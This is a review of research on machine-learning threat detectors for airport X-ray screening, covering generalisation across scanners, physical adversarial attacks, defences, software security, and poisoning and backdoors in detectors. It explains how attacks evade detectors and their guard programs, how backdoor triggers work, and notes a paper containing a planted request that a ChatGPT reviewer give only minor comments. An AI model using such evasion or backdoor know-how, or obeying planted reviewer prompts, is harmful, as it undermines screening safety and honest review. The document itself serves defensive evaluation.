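Airports replace their scanners, and suppliers sell software for machines from several makers, so detectors may have to work on images from scanners they weren't trained on. Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019) reported encouraging results from an early test of this in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained detectors to find firearms and knives in images from a Smiths Detection scanner and tested them on images from a Nuctech scanner, then did the reverse. Their best detector scored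 85 on Nuctech images after training on Smiths images, against 86 for one trained on Nuctech images. When trained on Nuctech images and tested on Smiths images, it scored 91, slightly better than when it was trained on Smiths images, but two other designs each lost about five points.

Later results are much worse. Cani and colleagues used images of ten categories of everyday objects, from knives to laptops, scanned on three machines. They trained each detector on images from one machine and tested it on images from another. The average mAP over the six pairings ranged from 41.6 to 65.3, depending on the detector. The difference from the 2019 result may come from the wider range of objects, but nobody has run the two tests under the same conditions.

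Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025), in *ALDI-ray*, used the same three-scanner collection. A conventional detector had a mean average precision of 40.2 on unfamiliar machines. They then also trained the detector on unlabelled images from the new machine, which one copy of the model labelled provisionally for another copy to learn from. This raised the mean to 56.4, and a larger network reached about 72.5. Average precision for knives, the weakest category, rose from 16.5 to 41.4, but for umbrellas it fell from 85.2 to 77.1, so an overall gain can hide a loss in one category.

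Neither paper reports scores for detectors tested on the scanner they were trained on, so the exact drop in performance on a new scanner is unknown. But the gain from unlabelled images suggests that unfamiliar scanners caused much of the poor performance. Heidari and colleagues say that people may not be able to see these differences between scanners. A screener looking at images from a new machine could therefore have no reason to suspect that the software was performing worse.

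The most recent result appears to reverse the trend. In *CRaFT-XDet*, Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) designed a detector to rely on the object rather than the background or the scanner. They report an mAP of 93.9 on SIXray, the subway images they trained it on. Without retraining, the detector scored 88.5 on OPIXray and 81.7 on HiXray, which contains airport images. Recall fell from 87.9 per cent on SIXray to 84.0 per cent on OPIXray and 79.8 per cent on HiXray.

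The HiXray score is hard to interpret. Cani and colleagues list guns, knives and hand tools for SIXray, but phones, laptops, chargers, drinks and similar belongings for HiXray. A detector cannot normally identify categories it was not trained on, and Hossain and colleagues do not explain how they matched the two lists. They also report SIXray results for handcuffs and lighters, which are not on the SIXray list. Their paper also contains a stray request for only minor comments if a reviewer uploads it to ChatGPT. Another group should repeat the experiment before any airport relies on it.

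The images in OPIXray, or the boxes that people drew on them, seem to be difficult for every detector, which probably explains one apparent failure in the same paper. On the stricter version of mAP, the detector's score fell from 80.2 on SIXray to 42.0 on OPIXray, and Hossain and colleagues blame distortions caused by the change of scanner. But the ten detectors that Cani and colleagues trained on OPIXray itself scored only 34.4 to 42.9 on that measure.

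The paper's most useful figures for a checkpoint come from a test that treated all prohibited items as one category. The detector found 1,697 of 1,807 items and missed 110, or 6.1 per cent. It also produced 521 false detections. Calculating a false alarm rate from that figure would require the number of harmless bags.

### Harmless objects that look like firearms

Gaus and colleagues also tested whether detectors could tell firearms from harmless objects with roughly the same outline. They made such objects and scanned them in bags on a third manufacturer's machine. The test set had 200 images with these imitations and 200 with real prohibited items.

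The detectors had found 83 to 100 per cent of real items in the two original collections, with false alarms below 0.4 per cent. In the new test, they raised false alarms on 5 to 21 per cent of the images with imitations and found only 40.5 to 85.5 per cent of the real items. The detector with the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, which the paper's abstract highlights, missed almost 60 per cent of the real items. The detector with the highest overall accuracy found 81 per cent and raised false alarms on 11.5 per cent of the images with imitations.

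The imitations explain the false alarms, which suggest that the software relied heavily on rough outlines. The unfamiliar scanner or the way the bags were packed is a more likely reason that it missed so many real items, since those were in the other 200 images. This makes the good transfer between the first two machines look less reliable. The imitations did not help anyone hide a weapon, but an attacker could still use them in an availability attack or to teach staff to dismiss the software's alarms.

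### A deliberate attack and its score

*X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of a deliberate attack, degraded detectors both in simulation and with real bags on a commercial scanner. In the physical tests, mean average precision fell from 91.35 without an attack to 76.17, 50.97 and 33.16 under three attack conditions.

A detector can have a low mAP and still raise an alarm for every weapon, so the largest fall, of 58 points, does not show that 58 per cent of the weapons got through. In an invented example, a detector examines 100 bags, of which 50 contain a folding knife and 50 a straight knife. It draws a good box around every knife, so every bag raises an alarm, but it gives 30 of each kind the other's name, and its confidence is no higher when it is right. For each category, precision is 0.4 and recall never gets above 0.4, so average precision is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16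 and the mAP is 16.

Suppose another detector correctly names every knife it finds and never raises a false alarm, but finds nothing in 40 of the bags, 20 of each kind. Its mAP is 60, far higher than the first detector's, although it lets 40 knives through and the first lets none through.

A badly placed box has a similar effect, because a detection with too little overlap counts as both a missed item and a false detection. At a checkpoint it would still produce an alarm, though a screener might look at the wrong part of the bag. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) criticizes mAP more generally because it combines location, classification and confidence in one number and cannot reflect the more serious consequences of missing a critical object.

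Mean average precision (mAP) can also understate how serious an attack is, because it depends on how a detector ranks its detections by confidence, while a checkpoint uses a fixed confidence threshold. If an attack lowered every confidence score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and mAP might hardly change. But many of the detections could fall below the threshold, and those bags would raise no alarm.

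The 2023 result is good evidence that physical objects can severely disrupt a learned X-ray detector, but it does not show how many blades would have passed without an alarm. To measure that, a tester would have to fix the threshold as an airport does, count the bags that contain a blade but raise no alarm of any kind, and report the false alarm rate on harmless bags at the same threshold.

The physical tests were also narrow, covering only blades in two-dimensional images and no certified CT systems. Because every category was a kind of blade, a detector could easily confuse one with another, which would lower mAP without letting any blade through.

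### Whether a human inspector would notice

*X-Adv* says in its ethics statement that a real attacker would still find it difficult to carry a prohibited item through, because human inspectors also check the luggage. It advises airports to keep employing these inspectors. This is reasonable where a screener views every image, since an attack on the software may leave the item visible to a person, but the statement doesn't measure how often people would recognise it.

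The reply is much weaker when screeners see only the bags that raise an alarm. They would still see a bag if the software flagged the blade but mislabeled it, but not if the software raised no alarm.

The mAP does not distinguish between these two outcomes, so the published scores do not show how dangerous the attack would be at such a checkpoint. It may be almost harmless if it mainly makes the detector confuse one kind of knife with another, or very dangerous if it mainly suppresses alarms.

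Later work on detectors has not always repeated the attack. Hossain and colleagues, for example, cite the 2023 study as evidence that detectors are vulnerable and include resistance to small disturbances among their training goals, but they report accuracy only on images that had not been attacked.

### Tests on CT images

CT should reduce ordinary failures because it separates objects that overlap in a flat image. *Multi-Class 3D Object Detection Within Volumetric 3D Computed Tomography Baggage Security Screening* (2020) identifies overlap and clutter as the main drawbacks of two-dimensional screening. It also reports that checkpoint CT at the time did not automatically detect prohibited items other than explosives.

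Early public experiments were small. *On the Evaluation of Prohibited Item Classification and Detection* (2020) used scans from one model of CT machine and looked only for bottles and handguns. It had 305 scanned bags with bottles and 267 with handguns, while the larger two-dimensional collections have tens of thousands of images. The paper tested ordinary detection, not deception. Suppliers have since trained products on far more CT data, so the 2020 experiments are a poor guide to what those products can do.

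For the same reasons, the fall from 91 to 33 is not a valid estimate for a CT lane. A CT detector should be harder to deceive, but it is still a learned model, and measuring its weaknesses requires testing attacks on CT images.

### Models that combine images and language

Conventional detectors can identify only the categories they were trained on. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, might recognise a wider range of items. So far, researchers have mostly tested small vision-language models on baggage, and the results are poor.

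In *STING-BEE*, Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on images from one airport scanner and tested it on two collections from other machines. It located 8.7 per cent of items correctly when the boxes had to overlap by half, and 21.5 per cent when a quarter was enough. Conventional detectors with the same training scored between 1.3 and 4.4 per cent at the stricter setting. Velayudhan and colleagues note that the model often recognised an item but boxed only part of it, and that in practice any flagged threat is enough to send the bag for inspection. As with mAP, low accuracy does not mean that the software would have flagged none of the other bags.

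In *OneFocus*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 18.5 on PIDray and 32.2 on their own test images. Three conventional detectors in their comparison scored between 8.7 and 10.1 on PIDray, whereas the ten detectors that Cani and colleagues trained on PIDray itself scored between 78.2 and 90.2. Much of a detector's success evidently depends on training on similar images.

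A model that answers questions can also fail in ways a conventional detector does not. Wen and colleagues included misleading questions in their tests, with deliberately tempting wrong answers. Their model answered 69.7 per cent of these correctly and STING-BEE 50.0 per cent. The wording of a question from a screener or another program could therefore affect whether such a model reported an item in a bag.

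Both models have about seven billion parameters and are far less capable than the leading general-purpose models of late 2026. Velayudhan and colleagues also show two scans in which GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to identify the threat, but those models are several generations old. None of these results shows how well a current frontier model would read a baggage image or how easily someone could deceive it.

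## Laboratory tests of defences

Most of the published evidence on protecting X-ray detectors from deliberate attack comes from *X-Adv*, the study that attacked them. It tested two ways of retraining the detector, and both recovered a large part of the score lost under attack, with almost no drop on ordinary images. *X-Adv* also tested a separate program for recognising attacked images, whose results at first seem contradictory. For other defences an airport might count on, such as CT or a second model, the evidence comes from tests on ordinary bags, tests on camera images or suppliers' statements.

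### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own detector while they train it. The objective is

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ *S*} *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *f*_θ for the detector, and *S* for the set of changes δ that an attacker may make. The inner part is the worst-case loss for one image, and the outer part gives the parameters that minimise the average of this loss.

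Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it. For each batch of labelled images, they calculate which changes would increase the loss and alter each image slightly in that direction, repeating this several times without leaving *S*. The labels stay the same. The developers then adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, often with some unaltered ones mixed in. They have to calculate new attacks for each batch because the model has changed. Training can therefore take several times as much computation, but the finished detector takes no longer to check a bag.

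The result depends heavily on *S*. *X-Adv* first trained a detector on generic digital perturbations, which are small changes spread over the whole image. This helped little against an attack with physical objects, and two of the five item categories scored 20 and 5 under attack. Training on simulated versions of the physical attack raised those scores to 56 and 58. The objects in the test differed from those in the training images, so the detector had not simply memorised them.

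The table gives the mAP for each kind of training, in simulation and on the commercial scanner.

| Training | Simulation, no attack | Simulation, attacked | Scanner, no attack | Scanner, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74 | 23 | 91 | 33 |
| With data augmentation | 74 | 47 | 91 | 51 |
| Adversarial | 73 | 53 | 91 | 59 |

In simulation, the adversarially trained detector had a different design from the other two. An undefended detector of that design scored 19 under attack, so adversarial training raised the score by about 34 points.

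On the real scanner, adversarial training had the higher average under attack, but its weakest category scored only 17.5, compared with 31.8 for data augmentation, which requires fewer resources. An attacker who can choose what to carry would care more about the weakest category than the average.

*X-Adv* does not state whether its researchers redesigned the attack for the retrained detectors. If they reused attacks prepared for an undefended detector, an attacker who tailored the attack to the retrained detectors would probably do more damage than these figures show.

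### A stronger version, tested on people

Results on camera images are better documented. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find people despite printed patterns designed to hide them. They combined strong changes in small areas of an object with very faint changes across the whole image. Each object had a 50% chance of receiving the strong changes, so the detector also learned from objects without them. To save time, they used each calculation to update both the attack and the model. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for adversarial training with faint changes alone.

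They then attacked the finished detectors with full knowledge of the defence. The undefended detector had an average precision of 37.3 against printed patches and below 1 against two kinds of patterned clothing. The PBCAT detector scored 77.6 against the patches and 60.2 and 56.4 against the clothing, although it had not trained on clothing attacks. On one set of ordinary photographs, it scored 95.4 and the undefended detector scored 96.2. Ten defences without adversarial training, including filters that cover suspicious areas of the picture, scored 6 or less against the clothing.

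The results also depended heavily on the model. On the main detector, training with faint changes alone gave scores of 30.5 and 39.6 against the two kinds of clothing. On a newer design, the same training gave 0.0 and 0.1, while PBCAT gave 16.8 and 56.8. A supplier would therefore have to test the defence again after changing the model.

Parts of PBCAT may not carry over to baggage. It defends against patterns on a surface, which an X-ray image does not show. Its training also makes some parts of the image lighter and others darker, whereas an object added to a bag can only weaken the beam. A supplier could keep the method but would have to replace the set *S* with changes that a real bag could produce. Li and colleagues also started from a network that other researchers had adversarially trained on a very large collection of photographs, and they consider this necessary. A supplier would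 need a similar network trained on X-ray images, or evidence that one trained on photographs is good enough.

Finding people is also easier than finding many kinds of object. When Li and colleagues tested 80 everyday categories, PBCAT raised the detector's score under attack from 18.4 to 37.8, but a detector with that score would still make many errors.

Other work on cameras shows how narrow the protection can be. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, tested a detector trained to resist attacks on stop signs, but attacks on cars still succeeded more than half the time. *ARMOR* (2026), unrelated to the Los Angeles patrol program of the same name, trained a detector to find cars from above. When a real car had a printed pattern on its roof, the defended detector's confidence was 0.75, while the undefended detector's fell to 0.01. But in tests with moving model cars and no attack, the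 defended detector did worse than the undefended one on blurred images, a weakness that a test on sharp images alone would have missed.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation adds altered copies of images to the training set without searching for the most harmful change. *X-Adv* placed a few simple artificial patches at random in the copies and trained on equal numbers of altered and original images. The detector could then learn to recognise a blade even when something unfamiliar appears in the image. In simulation, this raised the detector's score under attack from 23 to 47 and lowered its score without an attack by only 0.1 points.

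Random changes do not usually protect a model this well. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, found that training on random noise barely helped their digit classifiers. The random patches probably worked better because they roughly resembled the attack. If so, an adaptive attacker could search for changes that do not resemble the patches. *X-Adv* gives no separate result for such an attacker.

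Developers also cannot simply borrow augmentation methods from photography. *BGM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared several on PIDray, the dataset with deliberately hidden items. Without augmentation, the detector scored 68.4. Three popular methods that combine images lowered the score to between 66.7 and 67.7. One of them, which overlays two whole images, reduced the score for hidden items from 52.1 to 45.1. Liu and colleagues explain that transparency in an X-ray image depends on material and thickness, so blending two images at a fixed strength produces bags that could not exist.

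Their own method blends patches from a bag's background and patches of random colour into other parts of the same image. It raised the overall score to 70.1 and the score for hidden items to 52.9. Both gains were measured on ordinary images and simple concealment, with no attack on the model.

### Detecting the attack itself

A developer can also leave the detector unchanged and add a second program that separates attacked images from ordinary ones. Staff can then physically search any bag the program flags, even if nobody knows what the bag contains. *X-Adv* trained such a program on images attacked with an older method and tested it on images attacked with the paper's own method.

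Across four tests, the classifier labelled only 57 to 77 per cent of images correctly, but its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.97 to 0.99. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Both results can be true because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the share of correct labels also depends on the threshold. Suppose that in training, ordinary images score below 0.2 and attacked ones above 0.8, so the developer sets the threshold at 0.5. A new attack leaves weaker traces, and most of its images score between 0.2 and 0.5. They still rank above nearly every ordinary image, so the AUC stays close to 1. But if the test has 100 images of each kind and only 25 of the attacked ones score above 0.5, the program labels 125 of the 200 images correctly, or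 62.5 per cent.

The scores can also shift upwards, so that many ordinary images exceed the threshold. At a checkpoint, this would mean unnecessary searches, while the other case would mean missed attacks. The published figures do not distinguish between the two.

*X-Adv*'s conclusion that the classifier failed to generalise seems too pessimistic, because the ranking carried over well and a new threshold might solve much of the problem. An airport could set the threshold without any attacked images by scanning harmless bags on its own machine and choosing a value that, say, 1 per cent of them exceed.

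However, a high AUC does not guarantee that this would work. If 2 per cent of ordinary images scored higher than every attacked image, and the rest scored lower, the AUC would be 0.98, but with the threshold set for a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the program would catch no attacks. The area under a precision-recall curve also depends only on how the scores rank the images, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Hossain and colleagues' figure of 0.9998 for this area therefore does not confirm, as they say it does, that their detector's confidence scores are well calibrated.

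An adaptive attacker has to fool both the detector and the program that guards it. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, prepare the guard for this with the objective

min_φ E[ max_δ ( *L*_f(*x* + δ) + *L*_g(*x* + δ) ) ]

where *L*_f is the loss of the original classifier, *L*_g the loss of the guard, and φ the guard's parameters. The inner search looks for images that deceive both programs, and training then adjusts only the guard. On three photograph collections, Lapid and colleagues found that this greatly improved the detection of adaptive attacks without making the original classifier less accurate. They used small digital changes to photographs, so the method still needs a test with physical objects and X-rays.

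Some defences locate the attacked area and remove or repair it before the detector sees the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences for pedestrian detection, including several of this type. The defence that located the patches most accurately did not protect the detector best. Averages could also be misleading. Across 11 detectors, one defence had a mean average precision of 56.7 but fell to 6.4 in its worst case, while the most protective defence had a mean of 76.5 and a minimum of 55.8. Another defence took more than 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a busy lane.

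Zheng and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks could get past many of the defences. In their main comparison, NAPGuard, a program that looks for printed patches, raised one detector's average score from 46 to 86. When Li and colleagues designed attacks with NAPGuard in mind, it raised the score of a detector of the same type only from 37 to 47. The two studies used different attacks and training, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to make results from non-adaptive attacks hard to trust.

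### More views and CT

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dual-view X-ray Detection*, measured the benefit of a second view with 146,997 pairs of images from real transport hubs. Adding the side view to seven detectors raised their mean average precision by 0.3 to 2.4 points. The gain reached 25 points for umbrellas, but scores for most of the 12 categories did not change because the system used the side view only for the hardest ones. The categories were mostly everyday belongings such as phones and drinks, and the test did not include an attack.

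The system finds candidate objects in the side view, works out where they lie in the main view, and cuts out that part of the main image for a specialised model to examine. The side view therefore helps locate the object, but the final decision still depends on the main image. If an attack makes the item unrecognisable there, the side view may not help. *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* notes that most two-view systems merge the images without checking whether they are geometrically consistent.

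Experiments with other sensors suggest that a second source helps only in some conditions. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that combining a camera with a laser scanner usually made a detector more resistant to attacks on one of them, but that adversarial training against attacks on one sensor could weaken it against attacks on the other. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021) found that a second sensor gave only limited protection. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) reports that ordinary combined models were surprisingly vulnerable to attacks on a single source, but that training them to detect when one source disagreed with the others was an effective remedy.

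In these experiments, the attacker usually altered one source and left the other intact, but a physical object in a bag appears in every view. The model in *Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models* (2020) resisted attacks on any single view but not attacks on all of them. More views should still make an attack harder, but these results are not enough to calculate by how much.

Detection and false alarm rates also depend on how the software combines the views. Suppose each view alone misses 10 per cent of items and raises false alarms on 3 per cent of harmless bags, and that errors in the two views are independent. If an alarm in either view stops the bag, the system misses only 1 per cent of items, but its false alarm rate rises to 5.9 per cent. If both views must raise an alarm to stop the bag, the system misses 19 per cent of items. A network that merges the views into one score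 falls between these rules, and an attack on one view may outweigh good evidence in the other.

CT could plausibly help screening systems withstand attacks, but this benefit has not been measured. Suppliers told CASRA that CT images, despite their advantage with overlapping objects, have a lower spatial resolution. *On the Evaluation of Prohibited Item Classification and Detection* reported an mAP of about 76 for bottles and 88 for handguns in its early CT tests, which measured ordinary detection without attacks.

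### Alarms for dense areas and unusual objects

The software can raise the separate alarm for areas too dense to inspect without recognising any object, because it only has to check whether too little of the beam reached the detector. When that happens, the image contains almost no information about what lies in the beam's path, so staff have to open the bag or use another test.

This alarm has a different weakness from a learned detector, which makes it a useful second layer. It works against plain concealment but not against a clearly visible item that the model fails to recognise. CASRA's suppliers acknowledged that dense, heavy belongings also set it off. The survey does not report how much dense areas contributed to the overall false alarm rates or how many concealed items the alarm caught.

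Anomaly detection flags anything unusual instead of searching for a fixed list of prohibited items. In one common design, developers train a model to reconstruct images of harmless objects. The model reconstructs familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between an image and its reconstruction raises an alarm. In principle, this could catch an item that nobody had thought to include in the training set.

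*Evaluation of a Dual Convolutional Neural Network Architecture for Object-wise Anomaly Detection* (2019) used a different method because real adversaries may change their strategy. One network locates an electronic device in the bag, then another classifies it as normal or abnormal. The second network learns from examples of both, so it may still miss a new kind of abnormality. *Joint Sub-component Level Segmentation and Classification for Anomaly Detection* (2022) examined the parts inside such devices, using the scanner's raw measurements at two X-ray energies. What counts as normal is fairly well defined because devices of the same model have similar interiors.

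Detecting anomalies in a whole suitcase is much harder, because harmless luggage varies widely. Earlier systems had to be retrained for each new dataset, so Hassan, Akçay and Bennamoun (2021), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Instance Segmentation for Baggage Threat Recognition*, wanted a system that needed only one round of training and no labelled threats. An airport using such a system would still have to measure how often it flagged unusual but harmless bags. An anomaly detector is also a learned model, so an attacker could try to make a dangerous object look normal to it. These papers are about finding unusual objects, so their results are not evidence of protection against such an attack.

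### Using several models

An airport could also run several different detectors on each image. The closest X-ray evidence comes from simulated tests in which *X-Adv* designed attacks for one detector and tried them on three others. On images of blades, the four detectors scored 19 to 23 against attacks designed for them and 27 to 55 against attacks designed for another detector. On a larger collection of everyday items, they scored 63 to 67 without an attack, 33 to 39 against attacks designed for them, and 40 to 50 against attacks designed for another detector.

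The attacks were weaker against other models but still harmful. All four detectors used the same type of network to extract image features, so models with less in common might share fewer weaknesses. The robust detectors in *PBCAT* also did better against attacks designed for other models, scoring 60 to 83, compared with 56 to 78 against attacks designed for them. Combining adversarial training with different models is promising, but neither study tested the combination.

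Average scores do not measure how well a system that combines several models would perform, because the models may all miss the same items. An adaptive attacker would also prepare for all the models at once. If an alarm from any model stopped the bag, the attacker would have to deceive every model, but there would be more false alarms. A majority vote would reduce false alarms, but with three models the attacker would need to deceive only two.

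### How to test a defence properly

Testers should first use harmless bags to set the detector's alarm threshold, for example so that 5 per cent raise an alarm, and keep it fixed for the rest of the test. They should set the threshold separately for the defended and undefended detectors, at the same false alarm rate, so that a defence does not appear better simply because it flags more bags.

A detector's confidence threshold can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varied the threshold for six detectors that work on camera images. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the measured success rate of attacks on one detector from 4.5 to 81.2 per cent, and the rate also rose for the other five. An airport that raises the threshold to reduce false alarms may therefore make an attack easier, and a test at the old setting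 would no longer describe the system in use.

Testers need full knowledge of the defence and enough time to design attacks around it. They should be separate from the developers, who tend to test for weaknesses they already had in mind. If the system includes a guard program, dense-area alarms or several models, the attack has to get past all of them together. Testers should also try attacks outside the set used in adversarial training, because protection against familiar attacks is weak evidence of protection against new ones.

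The final test of a defence for X-ray screening should use real objects and real scans. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough for attacks on cameras, because printing errors and changes in lighting usually make a physical attack weaker than its digital version, but this argument is less convincing for X-rays. A simulation may leave out noise, scattered radiation or the manufacturer's image processing, and a defence may have learned to recognise traces of the simulation itself. Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels and found large differences in protection. The equivalent for baggage is to scan the same contents several times in different positions.

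The test should include at least one scanner that was not used to develop the detector or its defence. The team can set the threshold on that scanner with harmless bags, as an airport would, but should not retrain on attacked images from it. Detectors often perform worse on unfamiliar scanners even without an attack, so the test should include bags with prohibited items but no attack. It also needs harmless bags containing the objects used in the attack, because a detector that raises an alarm for every such object may have learned to recognise the test material without becoming better at finding weapons.

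The main result should be the share of attacked bags that raise no alarm of any kind, reported on average, for each category and for the most successful attack. Testing more bags gives a more precise estimate. If none of 300 independently packed bags gets through, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate for that kind of attack is below about 1 per cent. With 30 bags, the limit would be about 10 per cent. Neither figure applies to attacks the testers did not try, so they should repeat the work when the model changes or when someone publishes a stronger method. They can publish the rates and the test procedure while keeping the attacks confidential.

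## Security of scanner software, updates and training data

Laboratory test results for a detector apply to a checkpoint only if the checkpoint runs the same model, the model receives the image the scanner recorded, and its alarms can reach the staff. An attacker who can change the model, alter the image or block the alarm does not need an adversarial example.

### What an alarm depends on

Security starts with the training images and their labels. If people labelled some knives as harmless, the model will learn to ignore knives like them. Training produces a model file, a long list of numbers that nobody can read to see what the model will do. The supplier sends this file to airports and later replaces it with updates. At the checkpoint, the scanner's computer has to run the approved file with the approved alarm threshold. If the software runs elsewhere, the network has to carry the image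 and the result unchanged. The display has to show the screener both the image and the result. The log has to record them accurately, or nobody will be able to work out how a threat was missed.

The number of companies involved depends on where the software runs. In CASRA's 2023 survey, IDSS and Leidos ran their software on their own CT machines, while Auxilia used a separate computer. Neural Guard, SeeTrue and Pangiam could also use a central server, and Neural Guard offered a cloud service. A built-in program needs fewer connections, but the airport relies on one manufacturer for the scanner, the software and the updates. A separate computer adds a second supplier and another operating system to maintain. With two-dimensional X-ray, this computer typically sits between the scanner and the monitor, so a fault in it can affect the picture as well as the alarm. A central server is easier to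 guard than dozens of separate machines, but a compromise could affect every lane it serves.

For reasons of performance and certification, the suppliers chose not to let the software learn in operation. This also helps security, because inspectors can compare a frozen model with a fixed copy, which they could not do if the model changed every day.

### Images that cross borders

X-ray images of checked baggage can be sent to another country for review. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, helped to build a system called International Remote Baggage Screening, which sends images from the departure airport to US Customs and Border Protection. Officers review them while the aircraft is in the air, so some passengers arriving in the United States no longer have to collect their suitcases and put them through security again before a connecting flight (PNNL,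 2026). According to National Law Review's *New Checked Baggage Model Launches for International Connections* (2025), the system began in April 2025 with flights from Sydney. By August 2026, it also covered flights from London and Seoul to Atlanta, and from Seoul to Minneapolis and Detroit.

The platform is cloud-based, and PNNL expects more routes to join soon, according to GeekWire's *Airline security in the cloud* (2026). Airlines and airports have good reason to want these routes, because they save an estimated 25 to 40 minutes per passenger, according to GovCIO's *Cloud Modernization Fuels AI, Screening Capabilities at CBP*.

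Many parties handle or depend on these images. At Seoul's Incheon airport, Smiths Detection's CT scanners produce them in a standard format for security imaging. AviationPros' *Incheon Launches First Cross-Border Remote Baggage Screening System with U.S. Customs* lists eight organisations that took part in certifying the system before it entered service in August 2025, including two airlines, the airport company and agencies of two governments. Delta Air Lines' *Seoul Incheon (ICN) Checked Baggage X-Ray Images* says the airline shares the images and bag-tag data over a dedicated secure network.

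None of these accounts reports a security failure, and officers review the images, so this is not alarm-only viewing. But the change makes the layers of screening somewhat less independent. A connecting bag used to be scanned again in the United States, producing a new image. Now a second group of people looks at the first image. They may well notice something the first group missed, but if somebody altered the image before it left the departure airport, or attached it to the wrong bag tag, both groups would be judging the same false picture. The record that ties an image to a suitcase therefore needs as much protection as the image.

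### Poisoning and backdoors

A corrupted model is harder to discover than a corrupted image. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, measure how heavily an attacker has poisoned a training set by the poisoning ratio

α = *p* / (*p* + *b*)

where *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *b* the number of sound ones. Sometimes the attacker also gives the poisoned examples false labels. In other attacks the labels are correct, so an audit of the labels alone would find nothing wrong.

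Researchers call the signal that sets off a backdoor its trigger. Guo and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts pictures of horses, dogs and cats. It works properly unless a picture contains a golden star, in which case it always labels the picture "dog".

An ordinary accuracy test can miss a backdoor even if a few of the test bags happen to contain the trigger. If their share is *q*, the test measures a detection rate of

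*D*_test = (1 − *q*) · *D* + *q* · *D*_b

where *D* is the rate for ordinary bags with a prohibited item and *D*_b the rate for those that also contain the trigger. If one bag in 1,000 contained the trigger by chance and the model missed every one, a detection rate of 90 per cent would fall only to 89.91. Chance alone typically moves the result of a 1,000-bag test by about one percentage point, so nobody would notice.

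How much a defender can check depends on who the attacker is. Guo and colleagues distinguish attackers who run the whole training process from those who influence only part of it. The supplier can inspect the data if a contributor of images is dishonest, but the airport can examine only the finished model if the supplier itself is dishonest or an insider there controls the training.

A supplier may also import a backdoor without knowing it, because developers increasingly start from a network that someone else has trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, warns that backdoors can survive when developers retrain such a network for a new task. Adversarial training can bring the same risk. The defence in *PBCAT* depended on a network that other researchers had already trained, so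 a supplier that adopts it to resist evasion has another outside source to check.

No test of a backdoor in a baggage detector appears to have been published, so the evidence comes from other image tasks. The closest is *Poisoned Lung* (2026), a master's thesis on software that classifies chest X-rays. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent work on object detectors. Wang, Zhao and colleagues name security screening as a place where a backdoor would be dangerous, but they experimented with everyday photographs. They kept only backdoored models that scored above 60 mAP on ordinary images and below 5 when the trigger was present. This confirms that one detector can perform well on ordinary images and still fail when the trigger is present. The paper doesn't give the share of attempted attacks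 that succeed, because the researchers discarded the failures.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Wang and colleagues' method finds backdoors without needing the trigger or the model's internal numbers. A detector first proposes many candidate boxes, each with a category and a confidence score, and then discards the duplicates. The inspector runs the detector on ordinary images and counts how often each category appears among the reasonably confident candidates. In a model without a backdoor, each category's share of these candidates resembles its share of the training data. Wang and colleagues found that training a backdoor into the model shifts these shares, even when none of the inspected images contains the trigger.

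The inspector measures the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* stands for the shares among the candidates, *Q* for the shares in the training data, and *M* for the average of the two, it is

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* · log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* · log(*Q*/*M*)

with each sum running over all categories. Identical shares give zero. If guns and knives each made up half of the training data but 70 and 30 per cent of the candidates, the divergence would be about 0.02. The inspector flags the model when the figure passes a threshold.

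Over 288 models, the method was right 97 per cent of the time on average, 27 points better than the best applicable earlier method. That is probably somewhat optimistic for baggage. For the main results, Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on the models being tested, though they also tried setting it from sound models alone. More importantly, their attacks disrupted detection across the whole scene. A smuggler would want one item to disappear, and a backdoor that narrow might hardly change the shares. The inspector also has to obtain the training shares from the supplier, who could falsify them. Backdoored products are presumably rare, so most models the test flagged would be sound, just as most checkpoint alarms concern harmless bags.

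Other results are less encouraging. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a contest that gave entrants each model's parameters and a clean sample equal to 1 per cent of the training data. An established method classified about 60 per cent of the models correctly, and the winning team had to modify it in several ways to do substantially better. Guo and colleagues observe that each defence usually works well only against the kind of attack its designers had in mind.

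Defenders can also look for the trigger while the system is running. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* proposes checking whether a detector's output stays consistent when the image is transformed. It describes earlier defences as inadequate for detectors because detectors output many objects at once. At an airport, staff could search a bag by hand if the check raised a warning.

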